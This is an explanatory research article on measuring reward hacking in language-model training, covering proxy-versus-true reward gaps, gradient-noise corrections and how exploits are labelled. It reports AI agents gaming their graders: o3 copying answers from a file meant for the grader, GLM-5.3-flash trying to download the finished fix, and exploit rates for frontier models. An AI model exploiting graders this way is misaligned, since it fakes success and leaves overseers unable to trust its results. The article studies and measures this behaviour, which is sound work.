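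Comparing scores before and after removing a loophole gives a different answer from watching what the model does. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 language models as agents on tasks such as searching logs and training a small classifier. Restricting file access and tightening the checks cut the share of evaluations involving an exploit, as recorded in the agents' logs, from 6.5% to 0.8%, a fall of 5.7 percentage points. The success rate, which a grader calculated outside the agents' reach, fell from 83.2% to 82.8%, a difference of 0.4 points that is within chance variation. Both changes are useful to know, but only the change in success rate measures a loss of V.

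Swapping the hint, the method used to label answers in the gradient-fingerprint experiments, can mislabel answers by chance. A model that ignores the hint might solve a problem half the time. If it draws a new answer for each hint, half of its correct answers with the right hint will be followed by a wrong answer with the wrong hint, and the method will label those correct answers exploits. Drawing many answers with each hint and comparing the success rates avoids this error, but it measures how much the model relies on the hint overall and doesn't label individual answers.

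### Units and starting points

Subtracting the true objective V from the proxy U requires a common scale, and most proxies don't share one with V. Suppose a reward model's average score rises from 1 to 3 while the true success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The gap grows from 0.5 to 2.4. Dividing every proxy score by 50 doesn't change how the proxy ranks outputs, but the gap then falls from −0.48 to −0.54.

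*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends reporting both the proxy and true-objective curves, along with the change in the gap since the start if the two scores have a common scale. It cites a case in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% because the model had adopted the judge's vocabulary, while its precision in identifying defects didn't change. Pass rate and precision measure different things, so the difference between them would mean little, but reporting them side by side shows the exploitation clearly.

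The size of the gap before training matters because training can't have caused a gap that was already there. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports exploit rates on programming problems outside its training environment. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B went from 4% before training to 41% after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so training accounts for 37 percentage points of the final rate. For Qwen3-8B, the rate was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning, so the effects of the two stages can be separated.

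In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) tried two summary measures while training Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, and ignored correctness. The true reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero.

The first measure is a rolling correlation between the proxy and true rewards over the latest 128 answers. It has no units, so rescaling either reward leaves it unchanged. It ended at −0.020, well within the range of about ±0.09 that chance alone produces with 128 independent answers. It also stayed close to zero for most of the run, so it doesn't show when the divergence began. The correlation can also fall simply because the proxy scores of all the answers have become similar.

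The other measure is the regret gap. With Ū(t) and V̄(t) as the smoothed rewards at time t, it is

regret gap = [Ū(t) − Ū(0)] − a [V̄(t) − V̄(0)], with a = Cov(Ū, V̄) / Var(V̄)

Sahoo and Shenk assume the two rewards move together during the first tenth of training, and they estimate a from that period. The regret gap starts at zero and doesn't depend on the units of V, but it doubles if the proxy's scale doubles. The gap approached 2 at times and ended at 1.097.

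The assumption about the first tenth of training is doubtful here, because accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476 while the proxy reward rose. If V falls during the calibration period, a can be negative, and later falls in V then make the regret gap smaller. A separate calibration run on a trusted reward would be safer.

The size of the measured decline also depends on how V, the true reward, is scored. The study scored it as right answers minus wrong ones, which fell only from about 0.10 to 0.03 on a larger set of 320 questions. In the same run, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%.

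Part of the collapse may come from truncated responses rather than a learned reluctance to answer. Responses grew until they reached the 256-token limit, which could have cut off the final answer. Sahoo and Shenk point out that a test with a higher limit would distinguish between the two explanations. They trained with only one random seed.

### How much optimisation has taken place

Two runs with the same number of training steps can involve very different amounts of optimisation. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) gave every run on their simulated control tasks 5,000 updates, but within a single task the largest batch was up to 4,096 times the smallest. A step based on more data follows the gradient more accurately, so it usually achieves more. Comparing amounts of optimisation is even harder across different methods. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the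 Task* notes that a one-line change to a prompt can alter a model's behaviour greatly while a long addition may do little, so the length of an edit can't be converted into training steps or samples.

KL divergence can be measured for any method that changes the output distribution. In the gold-reward experiments, however, the same KL corresponded to different amounts of optimisation across methods and different room for improvement across model sizes.

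Plotting V against U avoids these conversions when every run uses the same proxy. When the proxies differ, researchers can replace each score with its rank among the starting model's outputs. This stops working once training produces outputs that score above nearly everything in the starting sample, because the rank then barely changes.

Averaging over seeds can hide the shape of the divergence. For example, V might stay at 0.6 and then drop to zero in each of ten runs, at step 100 in the first, step 110 in the second, and so on up to step 190. The average would then fall steadily by 0.06 every ten steps, although no run declines gradually. In coding experiments with deliberate loopholes, identical runs started exploiting them at quite different times, so individual curves are more informative than an average.

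### Noise in the gradients

The gradient cosine needs no common unit and no measure of pressure, but it is difficult to estimate from samples. Random directions in d dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√d, so if the noise is concentrated in 10,000 directions, chance cosines are about 0.01 and a measured cosine of 0.001 could be chance. The same measurement would be far too large to be chance if the noise were spread evenly over a billion parameters, where the typical cosine is about 0.00003.

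In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) showed how noisy policy gradient estimates were for simulated robots. They approximated the true gradient with ten million state-action pairs, then compared it with estimates from about 2,000, the usual number at the time. The cosine similarity between the two was low, fell as training progressed, and was sometimes zero or negative, but the robots still improved.

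They also compared the true reward with the surrogate objective that two policy gradient methods, PPO and TRPO, maximise at each update. This surrogate is a local approximation to the same reward, so a mismatch doesn't mean anyone specified the wrong goal. Early in training the two mostly agreed. Later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the true reward. With far more samples, the problem largely went away for TRPO but not for PPO. V can therefore fall because of the update method, even when the reward is correct.

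Wei and colleagues provide a formula for the effect of noise. The noise scale ν is the variance of the gradient from a single episode, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. For a batch of B episodes, the expected cosine between the estimated and true gradients is roughly

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where c is the cosine that remains with unlimited data, equal to 1 for an unbiased method. On a simulated running robot, ν was between 144 and 4,032 for one of their two methods, with longer episodes giving higher values. On a simpler pendulum task it was between 13 and 533. The formula's median error was 0.003 on the robot and 0.015 on the pendulum.

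Noise in the gradient estimates shrinks the measured cosine between the proxy and true gradients. If the real cosine is 0.30, ν = 4,032 for both gradients, and each is estimated from its own B = 64 episodes, then 1 + ν/B is 64. Each gradient's noise therefore divides the cosine by √64 = 8, and the measured value is about 0.30/64 = 0.005. If chance cosines are about 0.01 in size, the measurement will have the wrong sign nearly a third of the time. With 4,032 episodes for each gradient, the measured value would be 0.15.

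Repeating the measurement makes it possible to correct for sampling noise. Two independent estimates of the same gradient have an expected cosine (the self-cosine) of about 1/(1 + ν/B), which is 1/64 here. Dividing the measured cosine between the proxy and true gradients by the geometric mean of their self-cosines gives 0.005 × 64, or about 0.3. The correction also multiplies the chance error by 64, so it can't replace a larger sample.

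Using the same episodes for both gradients creates a different bias, because the same random directions appear in both estimates and the noise no longer cancels. When noise dominates, the measured cosine moves towards the correlation between the proxy and true scores instead of towards zero. In the earlier example with eight answers, that correlation was 0.29, but similarity between the exploits made the real cosine −0.10, so shared samples could make a harmful step look beneficial. Experiments with planted hints should use separate samples for the two gradients.

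Wei and colleagues measured gradient noise only in small networks on control tasks. For language models, *GradAlign* (Yang, Du and colleagues, 2026) normally estimates each training problem's gradient from only 16 samples. It calculates the cosine between that gradient and the average gradient on a small set of trusted problems, then trains on the quarter of training problems with the highest cosines.

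Even with so few samples, the cosines were useful for ranking problems. In one test, the researchers replaced the rewards of half the training problems with coin flips. At the start, only 17.8% of the problems the method selected were corrupted, but this rose to 29.9% by step 100. Average test accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 37.2% for random selection. A coin-flip reward has an expected gradient of zero, so this test measures whether the method can separate signal from noise. An exploit has a consistent gradient, and the method might rate it highly if it shares features with good answers.

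A negative cosine between the gradients of two problems is weak evidence of conflict. *GUPO* (2026) compared the gradients of different problems in the same training batches, all trained with the same reward. Of 563 pairs, 46.5% had a negative cosine, close to the 50% expected from random directions.

### Answers that are partly honest

Many measurements label each answer as either honest or an exploit, but an agent can do both in one run. In one of Thaman's tasks, the agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log. o3 found a file intended for the grader and copied the identifiers from it, using two tool calls instead of the roughly eight an honest solution takes. The output was correct, so the benchmark recorded the run as both a success and an exploit.

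*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes a run in which GLM-5.3-flash tried to download the finished version of the code it was supposed to fix. The sandbox had no network access, so the model looked for later versions on the machine, found none and worked out the fix by analysing the code. This run counts as an exploit if runs are labelled by what the model attempted, but as honest if they are labelled by where the answer came from.

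Separate scores for correctness and exploitation preserve more information than a single combined score, provided that researchers also report how often the two occur together. Without that figure, a success rate of 83.2% and an exploit rate of 6.5% would mean that between 0% and 7.8% of the successes could have involved an exploit. For long tasks, marking each step would show how much of the work was done without exploits.

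Researchers also disagree about how to treat fixes that a model remembers from training. Gui counts them as honest work because the knowledge was in the model before the run began. OpenAI treats them as contamination that makes the score unreliable. Both positions are reasonable, since Gui is measuring conduct during a task and OpenAI is measuring ability on new problems.

### Exploitation rates in frontier models

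Thaman's results show how much exploit rates depend on the model and the difficulty of the task. Harder versions of the task required more honest work but offered the same exploits.

| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks (%) | Exploit rate, harder tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
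| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share a base model, but developers trained R1-Zero further with reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero's much higher rate of exploitation fits the view that reinforcement learning encourages exploitation, although the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

A program counted the exploits by applying fixed rules to each agent's commands and file accesses. Each step counted as one observation when agents did tasks one at a time, but a linked chain of up to seven tasks also counted as one. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, then checked 50 unflagged runs and found no missed exploits. However, even if 6% of unflagged runs contained an exploit, a sample of 50 would contain none about one time in 22. The rules could have missed nearly as many exploits as they caught, and Thaman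 describes the exploit rates as lower bounds.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. Gui's study from November 2026 tested newer ones: eight models from Chinese developers, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. Each model attempted 20 difficult repairs to large open-source projects three times, in a sandbox from which Gui had removed every trace of the solutions. On 18 of the 20 tasks, at least one of the eight models searched for the answer. Claude Opus 4.8 met the criteria on one task, and Gui considers its behaviour there ordinary engineering.

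Gui counted attempted exploits, none of which could succeed, and chose tasks likely to provoke them. The result therefore can't be compared with Thaman's percentages or used to estimate how often the models exploit everyday tasks. The study also left out OpenAI's models because they weren't compatible with its software.

The wording of a task also affects the rate of reward hacking. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that every model it tested hacked far more often on ambiguous programming problems than on clear ones. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell with each new generation. The paper cautions that exploitation may have moved to harder problems instead of becoming rarer, and the measured rate on a benchmark of fixed difficulty would fall in either case.
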